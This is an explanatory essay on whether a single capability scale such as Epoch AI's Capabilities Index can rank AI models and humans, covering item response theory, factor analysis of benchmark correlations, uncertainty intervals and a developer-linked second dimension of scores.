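# Can one capability scale rank different AI systems and humans?

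## What it means to place test-takers on one scale

A capability scale is a number line for ability. A statistical method uses the results of many tests to give each AI system one number, and these numbers rank the systems. Such a scale is useful because leading systems often reach full marks on a new test within months or a few years, and because two systems that never took the same test are hard to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines dozens of tests into one scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues concede that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, but they chose one because it was the simplest thing to try.

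People may want to use a single capability score to rank rival developers' systems, compare those systems with human experts, or set a threshold in a safety rule. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying when one score can support similar uses for people, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Benchmarks, items and test-takers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An item is one of those tasks, such as a competition mathematics problem with a numerical answer, or a software bug that counts as solved when the repair passes a set of checks. A test-taker is any AI model, person or group of people that takes the benchmark.

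When the test-taker is an AI, it must be clear exactly what was tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A model with scaffolding, such as a browser and planning software, may pass items that the bare model fails. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which has an online textbook on measuring AI, says every evaluation, however elaborate, ends in a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. Each cell holds a pass, a fail, a partial score or a blank. Because scaffolding can affect the results, the lab gives each combination of model and scaffolding its own row.

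The simplest summary of a row is the share of items the test-taker got right. NIST, the US government's standards institute, points out in *New Report* (2026) that this share can be used to measure either how well a model does on these particular items or how well it would do on the much larger pool of similar items they came from. Most readers of benchmark results want to know about something broader than either. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics, and little about its score on any one mathematics benchmark. That ability is a latent variable, a quantity that statisticians infer from scores because nobody can observe it directly.

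### How a language model is made

Nearly all the AI test-takers in these comparisons are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers make them in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and its internal connections are adjusted to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and general knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well.

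In post-training, the next stage, the developer may train the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects people's preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from a program, since a program can often check whether the answer is right. Many recent models also reason at length, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This takes more computing power at the time of use but lets them solve harder problems. According to the same report, progress during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

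Two models can therefore reach the same score for different reasons. One may do so because of a bigger pretraining run, another because of long reinforcement learning on problems much like those in the test. A small model may have learned from the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. A training regime is the way a developer made a model, and a model family, such as Llama or Qwen, is a set of models that share a developer or a base model. Both matter to a common scale because a test may suit one family or regime better than another.

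### The factor model and the IRT curve

Statisticians connect ability to scores in two closely related ways. The older is the factor model, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904. For a test with a continuous score it reads:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of a test-taker of average ability, which is set to zero by convention. The factor loading is how much the expected score changes for each unit of ability. The error term covers everything else, both luck and whatever is peculiar to that test. If a coding test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10, a test-taker one unit above average should score about 60.

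Ability is the only term that different tests share, so it has to produce all the correlation between them. When scores and ability are in standard units (average 0, standard deviation 1), the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. This makes a wrong model fairly easy to detect, because with six tests, a single factor must reproduce fifteen correlations from six loadings. Statisticians call a latent variable a general factor when it accounts for much of what all the tests in a set have in common.

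Item response theory (IRT) works at the level of single items, which a test-taker passes or fails. Education researchers rely on it for large assessments such as PISA, the international comparison of school students. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review a whole range of IRT models. A standard one gives the chance of success, P, as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the test-taker's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success, and its discrimination, a, sets how sharply success rises around that point. Plotted against ability, P traces a stretched S that climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. (For multiple-choice items a further version raises the floor, since a pure guess among four options succeeds a quarter of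 the time.)

Take two test-takers with abilities 0 and 1, an easy item with difficulty −1 and a hard one with difficulty 2, and let a = 1 throughout. For the weaker test-taker on the easy item, θ − b is 1, so P = 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The other three cases work the same way:

| | Easy item (b = −1) | Hard item (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 0 | 73% | 12% |
| Ability 1 | 88% | 27% |

One step up in ability multiplies the odds of success on each of the two items by about 2.7. On the easy item, the odds rise from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1.

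The two models are closely related. Chen and colleagues show that recording only whether a factor-model score clears a pass mark gives an IRT model, whose curve has almost the same shape as the one above. The ECI also uses that S-shaped curve, with a whole benchmark in place of the single item.

IRT also assumes local independence, which means that once a test-taker's ability is known, success on one item gives no further information about success on another. This assumption fails when, for example, several items are about the same reading passage, because a test-taker who misreads the passage will tend to miss all of them.

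### Why stable reversals count against a single scale

Suppose test-taker A has more ability than test-taker B, and every item's curve rises with ability. Then A has a better chance of success than B on each item. A benchmark's expected score is the sum of these chances, so A's expected score is higher on any benchmark made of such items. This holds however much the items differ in difficulty and discrimination. Steep and shallow curves may even cross, so that the harder of two items for A is the easier one for B, but A still has the better chance on both.

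If A reliably beats B at mathematics and B reliably beats A at coding, no two positions on one line can reproduce both results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives this case as an outright violation of the condition that all items rank the models in the same order. Each model then needs at least two numbers, and ranking the models overall requires someone to decide how much weight coding gets relative to mathematics.

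The requirement that curves only rise is important because a single scale could accommodate all sorts of reversals if curves could rise and then fall. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) notes that one-dimensional models with such curves fit test data better, but calls this a kind of cheating because the models have probably combined several traits into one.

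A reversal also has to be stable, because luck alone can produce one on a single item. About 9% of the time, the weaker test-taker will pass the hard item in the table while the stronger one fails it. But over 250 items like the easy one, the stronger test-taker should lead by about 15 percentage points, and chance would reverse that lead in only about one in 100,000 such tests.

Real models show reversals much too large to be due to chance. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers of 1,348 downloadable language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The total scores of two of the models, a variant of Phi-3-mini and a distilled DeepSeek model, differed by only 14 correct answers. If a single scale described them, they should perform about equally well on every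 kind of task. But the Phi model scored 92% on ordering adjectives and 22% on geometric shapes, while the DeepSeek model scored 56% on both. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 items, more than a third of the total.

That is strong evidence against one number as a full description of these models, which are well behind today's leading systems, but it doesn't show that they differ in two kinds of ability. In one task of yes-or-no logic puzzles, Luo and colleagues found a model that got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and another that did the opposite. The two models' ranking therefore reverses completely depending on whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No". Almost certainly, each model was giving the same reply every time and neither was doing any logic. A stable reversal proves that something besides a single ability affects the scores, but it takes further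 work to find out whether the cause is a second ability or a fault in the test.

Reversals are compatible with a weaker claim, that a higher position on a general factor means better results on average over many tests, with exceptions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, allows each item its own latent variable in addition to those it shares with other items. In the factor model, part of the "error" is then a lasting strength or weakness on that particular test. A general factor may still account for most of the differences between test-takers. How large the exceptions are, and whether they correlate with developer or training method, are empirical questions.

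### The argument for one scale

The case for ranking everything on one scale, and for attaching safety duties to it, takes five premises.

1. **Scores share one factor.** Test-takers who do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and a single latent variable accounts for most of that pattern.

2. **The factor is a capability.** Something makes the scores move together, and it has to be an ability to do the work. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose authors copied the items from a popular tutorial site. The top scores go to the models that had the site in their training data. The results are perfectly repeatable, and they measure memory for particular solutions.

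3. **Tests work alike for every kind of test-taker.** Equal ability should bring equal expected scores across model families, across training regimes, and for people as well as machines; psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. Without it, scores might share one factor among Llama models and one factor among people, and still give no common line for both. There is already some reason for doubt about people. When NIST estimated how hard 22 language models found the science questions in the benchmark GPQA Diamond, the estimates bore only a weak relation to the difficulty labels from the question writers. People and models may find different questions hard, though the writers may also have misjudged how hard their questions are for people.

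4. **Distances on the scale mean something.** An order alone places one model above another without any statement of how far. To call one gap twice another, the scale needs units that hold their size along its length, as degrees Celsius do: the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°.

5. **The number tracks what a safety commitment cares about.** If a developer promises stronger safeguards once its models could give serious help with a cyberattack, the score has to rise with that particular danger. A general score could climb because of better essays and better geometry.

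If all five hold, one number can rank AI systems from any developer, place people among them, and mark the point at which a safety duty begins. Few uses need all five. Meaningful distances on the scale and a comparison to people are both unnecessary for telling which of two similar models from one developer is more capable, but a rule that applies to every developer at a stated margin above human experts needs both.

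## How a single capability score is computed

The ECI starts from a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. For the first version, Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the cells. Many cells are empty because the scores would reveal little. An early model would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Few people run recent models on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, because those models would answer almost every question correctly.

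Some of the scores came from Epoch's own test runs, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, where set-ups vary. If a model had results on one benchmark under several settings, the team kept the highest. Epoch still does this, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which refits the index with a separate row for every level of reasoning effort. One row of Epoch's table may therefore combine scores that a model achieved under different settings.

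The current ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how good a model is.

### One curve for each benchmark

Every model gets one number, its capability C. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha). The IRT curve connects the three:

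expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

As with a single item, the difficulty is the capability at which the expected score is 50%, and the slope, like discrimination, determines how sharply the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

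*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the precision of benchmarks, explains that the slope depends largely on the mix of easy and hard questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, scores rise sharply once models reach that level, and the benchmark separates models well within a narrow range. If difficulty varies widely, scores rise slowly, and the benchmark covers a wider range with less precision at each point.

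Ho and colleagues assumed that scores rise in a straight line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy or too hard. They then smoothed the corners where the line flattens, which produced the S shape. They also tried the version with sharp corners, and it predicted scores just as well. The benchmark data therefore support a curve that rises and then levels off, but not this S-shaped curve in particular.

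### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose model A has taken only benchmark X, and model B only benchmark Y. A scored 73% and B scored 62%, but Y may be much harder than X. An older model, C, has taken both. (The scores are invented.)

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | – |
| Model B | – | 62% |
| Model C | 50% | 27% |

If both slopes are 1 and X has a difficulty of 0, model C's 50% on X gives it a capability of 0. C scores 27% on Y, which the curve predicts for a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty, so Y has a difficulty of 1. A's 73% on X places it one unit above X, at 1. B's 62% on Y places it half a unit above Y, at 1.5, so B ranks above A despite its lower score.

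This comparison assumes that model C's scores accurately reflect how hard X is relative to Y. Suppose C's developer trained it on problems very similar to those in X, and this raised its result there by one unit. Without that training, C would have scored 27% on both benchmarks, X and Y would look equally hard, and A would lead B by half a unit. The training therefore puts B ahead of A, even though B never took X and has no connection to C.

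If X suits A instead, the error is different again. Four different stories fit the invented scores perfectly:

| Who gets a one-unit boost on X | A's real ability | B's real ability | Real leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1.5 | B, by 0.5 |
| Only A | 0 | 1.5 | B, by 1.5 |
| Only C | 1 | 0.5 | A, by 0.5 |
| Both A and C | 0 | 0.5 | B, by 0.5 |

Nobody could tell from these four scores alone which explanation is true. In the last row, X suits A and C equally, so the two boosts cancel, and X is just an easier benchmark for everyone who takes it. The harm comes when a benchmark helps some test-takers but not others.

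Real data contain many more links. In Ho and colleagues' table, the average model has about seven scores, and the average benchmark has scores for about 35 models. If the models' quirks are unrelated, they will mostly average out over that many links. But quirks shared by all of one developer's models will not average out, no matter how many of those models the table includes.

### Fitting the curves and fixing the anchors

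No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits every real score exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a standard computer routine that adjusted them together to minimize the total of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values kept the estimates steady. The routine takes a few seconds and fits 253 numbers to the 1,324 scores.

Someone has to choose the scale's zero point and unit size, because the data don't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each prediction the same, since only the difference C − D enters the formula. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged.

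In the paper, WinoGrande's difficulty was fixed at 0 and its slope at 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch instead sets those two models at 130 and 150. The 0.84 gap between them becomes 20 points, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's score of 1.60 in the paper converts to 125, close to the 126 that Epoch published for it in September 2026.

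An ECI of 130 has nothing to do with an IQ of 130, although the figures look similar and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. An IQ score describes a person's place in a population, while the ECI has no reference population and no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026.

Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each number instead of one best value. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. To compare two models, one can count how often the first scores above the second across the many solutions that fit the data. The new version also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark,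 so an erratic benchmark affects the results less than a consistent one.

The published ECI is the average of a model's plausible capability values. The calculation starts from very wide, flat assumptions about capability and uses no information about the model's developer, release date or computing power.

### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues tested their least-squares version with ten-fold cross-validation. They set aside a tenth of the scores, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the missing tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every score. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in the held-out scores and were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

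The 86% is a good result for a method that gives each model a single number, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works. The table includes very easy and nearly impossible benchmarks, and weak and leading models, so any sensible ranking would capture much of the variation. A harder test is to measure the fit within a single benchmark, where knowing which benchmarks are easy no longer helps. On that test, the fit accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% in those with more than 40.

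On WeirdML, an error of 10 points corresponds to about five ECI points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A single benchmark therefore can't determine the order of models with similar scores, though a dozen might if their errors were independent.

Some of the prediction errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension with a similar profile. When errors vary by developer, a Claude model's rank against a Gemini model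 depends partly on how many coding and image benchmarks are in the table.

### How wide the intervals are

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score. The values below are from September 2026, when Epoch still calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, or refitting the index many times on randomly resampled data to see how much the scores vary.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
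| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |

Epoch fixes the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by definition, so they have no interval. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to these two anchors. This partly explains why GPT-5.1, which is right next to an anchor, has such a narrow interval, while the interval for StableLM, a small and weak model from 2023, spans 39 points. A mistake about the anchors also affects every other score. If the benchmarks exaggerate GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that lead is still fixed at 20 points, so all the other gaps on the scale come out too small.

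Scores can change when Epoch AI adds data, even for models with no new results. In an earlier table, Epoch scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval of 151.54 to 158.38, and GPT-5.2 at 152.03. By September, Gemini 3 Pro was at 153.06 and GPT-5.2 was ahead at 153.31. Both changes were well within the earlier intervals, so the original two-point gap was too small to settle which model ranked higher.

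The interval in that earlier table extends 4.4 points above the estimate but only 2.5 below, probably because the curves flatten near full marks, where a high score is compatible with a wide range of capabilities. A similar problem occurs at low scores. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, since almost every model still scored near zero on them.

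All of these intervals are computed assuming that the one-number model is correct. If model C in the invented example had a boost on X, more scores with the same boost would narrow the interval around B but leave it in the wrong place.

### What benchmark totals leave out

The ECI uses only a model's overall score on each benchmark, not which questions it got right. For MMLU, a broad exam of about 16,000 questions, it uses a single average. Ho and colleagues chose overall scores because many benchmarks have no other published results, and they preferred covering a wide range of tasks to having finer detail on a few.

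Averaging a model's answers into one benchmark score loses a lot of information. For example, the Phi and DeepSeek models that Luo and colleagues compared would have nearly the same score on BIG-Bench Hard, one of the benchmarks in the ECI paper, however different their answers were.

Fitting to benchmark totals also makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark at random into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though no model has answered any new questions. The split would not change a fit to individual answers. The least-squares version weights each total equally, so a score from 50 questions counts as much as a score from 5,000.

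### An average instead of a latent score

Summarizing benchmark results in one score does not require assuming that a common ability lies behind them. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages a model's results with fixed weights. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a composite of 10 tests. The index is like a consumer price index, which combines the prices of bread and rent without any theory that one hidden quantity drives both.

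An average has the advantage that everyone can see the weights. It also needs no anchors, and testing one model never changes another model's value. But every model has to take every test, because skipping the hardest one raises a model's average. And when the company replaces a test that has become too easy, it has to retest the old models to compare their values with the new ones.

An average also counts each percentage point the same, so going from 90% to 95% on a test adds as much as going from 50% to 55%. On the ECI's curve, the first gain takes almost four times as much extra capability as the second, if the slope is the same. Large differences in capability shrink to a few percentage points near full marks, so a result in that range is weak evidence of how capable a model is. A model's ECI score depends mostly on the benchmarks close to its level, so a weak model and a strong one get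 their scores from largely different tests.

The bigger difference is that the ECI implies a predicted score for every blank cell in the table, which a new test run can prove wrong. A fixed-weight average implies nothing about tests outside its list, so new results on those tests can't prove it wrong, but it also gives no reason to expect the leading model to lead on an eleventh test.

Neither method settles which system took the test. When Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, a safety filter passed roughly 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the score described the two models together. Most evaluators used the model's API, the interface for other programs, where flagged tasks were refused. They could either switch on the fallback to Opus 4.8 or count each refusal as a failure, which lowers the score for reasons that have little to do with ability.

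### What the choice of benchmarks decides in advance

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It also needs scores between 0 and 1, which rules out contests where people vote for the better of two answers. Ho and colleagues think their set still probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The fit finds the one number that best explains the scores in the table, so if the table contains mostly mathematics benchmarks, the "general" capability will heavily reflect mathematical ability. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field.

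Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting their model 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the list. The median yearly rate of progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full list, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the overall trend doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about individual models, and it can't reveal a bias in the whole list, because a random selection from a list heavy in mathematics will usually be heavy in mathematics too.

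They also tested whether developers' favourite benchmarks make models look better than they are, by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with ten on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about three ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, so the test gives no firm evidence of gaming. With so few benchmarks, though, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch says that developers may report their best results selectively, so it adds results from its own runs and independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them harder for benchmarks. If so, the ECI understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

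Anthropic builds its own index with the same method but a different set of benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, the company introduced it in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. The index combines outside benchmarks with Anthropic's internal ones. Internal tests have an advantage because other developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. But nobody outside the company can redo the calculation without those scores, and the two indices may give a model different scores even if both use the same anchors. The Policy Lab's refit also gives values that differ from Epoch's, and the lab lists the different set of benchmarks as one of three main reasons.

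Epoch AI shows how the choice of benchmarks affects a model's score by publishing separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. For mathematics and software, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from the relevant benchmarks alone. For cybersecurity, however, the general index contains almost no benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 and fit everything again. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computer systems while its general ECI hardly changed.

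## Whether benchmark scores share one general factor

The ECI predicts held-out scores well with one number per model, which indirectly supports the argument's first premise, that scores share one factor. Researchers have also tested this premise directly by studying how benchmark scores correlate across models. Nearly all of them find one large factor, but they disagree about how many smaller factors exist, partly because they count them in different ways.

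### How correlations produce a factor

In a positive manifold, every test in a set correlates positively with every other, so test-takers who score above average on one tend to do so on the rest. People's scores on intelligence tests form a positive manifold, and scores on AI benchmarks mostly do too.

If the correlations are sizeable, a large first factor follows by arithmetic. For example, three tests in standard units each have a variance of 1, for a total of 3. If every pair correlates at 0.8, the sum of a test-taker's three scores has a variance equal to the three variances plus twice each of the three correlations, or 3 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8. Dividing by the number of tests makes this comparable to the variance of a single test and gives 2.6, which is 87% of the total. No other way of weighting the tests captures more. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component and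 2.6 its eigenvalue.

With k tests and an average correlation of r between them, the first principal component explains at least r + (1 − r)/k of the variance. When there are many tests, this minimum is close to r, so a high average correlation and a large first component are nearly the same finding.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the total variance in a table, including variance from luck and each test's peculiarities. Factor analysis fits the factor model, which uses factors to explain only what the tests share. In the example, one factor with a loading of 0.89 on every test reproduces the correlations and accounts for 80% of the variance, against 87% for the first component. The gap widens when the tests have less in common. If the three correlations were 0.4, the first component would account for 60% of the variance and the factor for 40%.

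A factor model can also fail to fit the data, even though principal components can be computed for any set of scores. Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.9, as do two coding tests, and every mathematics test correlates with every coding test at 0.6. The first principal component covers 78% of the variance, but a single factor can't produce these correlations. Under a single factor, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings. Multiplying the two within-subject correlations should therefore give the same result as multiplying two cross-subject correlations that together involve all four tests, but the first product is 0.81 and the second is 0.36.

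Common rules for choosing the number of factors miss the split between mathematics and coding in the four-test example. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it covers more variance than a single test has. Parallel analysis keeps the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those found in random data of the same shape. The second eigenvalue in the example is 0.7, so both rules keep only one factor. Eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, so a very large first one leaves little for the others.

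A stricter check is to fit a model with a given number of factors and measure how closely it reproduces the correlations. One common measure, the comparative fit index (CFI), is 0 for a model that treats all the tests as unrelated and 1 for a perfect match. By convention, a CFI of 0.95 or higher counts as good.

### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks from the HELM collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A rule that balances fit against simplicity pointed to three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and they concluded that language model capabilities are not monolithic.

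Twenty-nine models are very few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70, but a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same three groups. Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, which means that the first principal component would cover at least 58% of the variance. The percentages they report for their factors are smaller because they rotated them, a routine step that spreads the variance out so that each factor matches a recognisable group of tasks.

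The language-modelling factor probably reflects how developers trained the models. Several of its tasks measure how well a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to score lower on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Factor analysis tends to separate two kinds of score when training pushes them in opposite directions.

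Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used many more models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 that is usual for people across a wide range of tests.

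The four planned abilities did not emerge, and the model that contained them gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly and a two-factor model was only a little better. Ilić and Gignac therefore used a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a narrower factor uncorrelated with it. Their narrower factor covered knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. This model fitted well (CFI = 0.98), and its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. It has two factors, as Kearns describes it, although Ilić and Gignac stress the general one.

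The 65.6% is probably too high for AI benchmarks in general, because nine of the 12 tests were slices of MMLU. Three of the knowledge slices correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were statistically almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow set of tests may have inflated the factor, and note that none measured spatial ability. Longer tests also correlate more strongly because luck affects their scores less. Among the six shortest tests, with about 50 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

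### Recent models and harder benchmarks

The models in both studies are now obsolete, but the large factor also appears in newer data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

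The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. LiveCodeBench had a loading of 0.93, which implies a correlation of about 0.87 with GPQA Diamond, so the science exam and the programming test rank these models in nearly the same order. The implied correlation is lower, at 0.63, between Humanity's Last Exam and τ-Bench, which tests how well a model holds a conversation while using tools.

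*One Capability or Many* (2026) reports a first component that explains 79.4% of the variance in benchmark scores among frontier models. Its eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, while random data rarely gave a first eigenvalue above 1.79. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a higher share, 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The 90% and 0.04 figures both come from small samples, and they show how much the choice of tests can matter.

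Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small gap is good evidence for a general factor, because if mathematics and coding depended on separate abilities, the correlation across categories should be much weaker. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

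Even if a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in benchmark scores, the weaker of two models can still score higher on many benchmarks. The remaining variation has a standard deviation half that of the scores. Suppose it is independent and normally distributed. If two models are one standard deviation apart on the general factor, the weaker one will then score higher on about one benchmark in nine. If they are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, it will score higher on about four in ten. The general factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones quite reliably, but it is little help in predicting which of two leading models will do better on a given test.

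### The second dimension: "Claudiness"

Variation in scores that a general factor doesn't explain would be less of a problem for a ranking if it were unrelated to who made the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a pattern in this variation, using the data behind an early version of the ECI. The analysis included benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Before running principal component analysis (PCA), which needs a complete table, it filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

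The first component accounted for about half the variance. All the weights listed for it were positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, as expected of a general factor. The second component was much smaller, and in a parallel analysis it was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. The remaining components looked like noise.

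These are the largest weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by an AI agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
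| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it does better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The post's author first interpreted the component in much the same way, and then a colleague summarized it as "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4o.

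The low group contains both GPT-5, then one of the strongest models in the data, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A dimension separate from general capability should mix strong and weak models in this way. The same pattern would also be expected if developers have different priorities, and Epoch AI points out that Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents.

The statistical evidence is weak, though. The component barely passed the test against random data, and filling in missing scores may have affected it. If most of the models with scores on agent benchmarks came from one developer, the filled-in scores would repeat that developer's profile. The finding is more credible because the analysis didn't use information about who made each model, yet it still placed five models from one company at one end and five from another at the other. Ho and colleagues' prediction errors also support the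 finding, but they come from nearly the same data and so are not independent confirmation.

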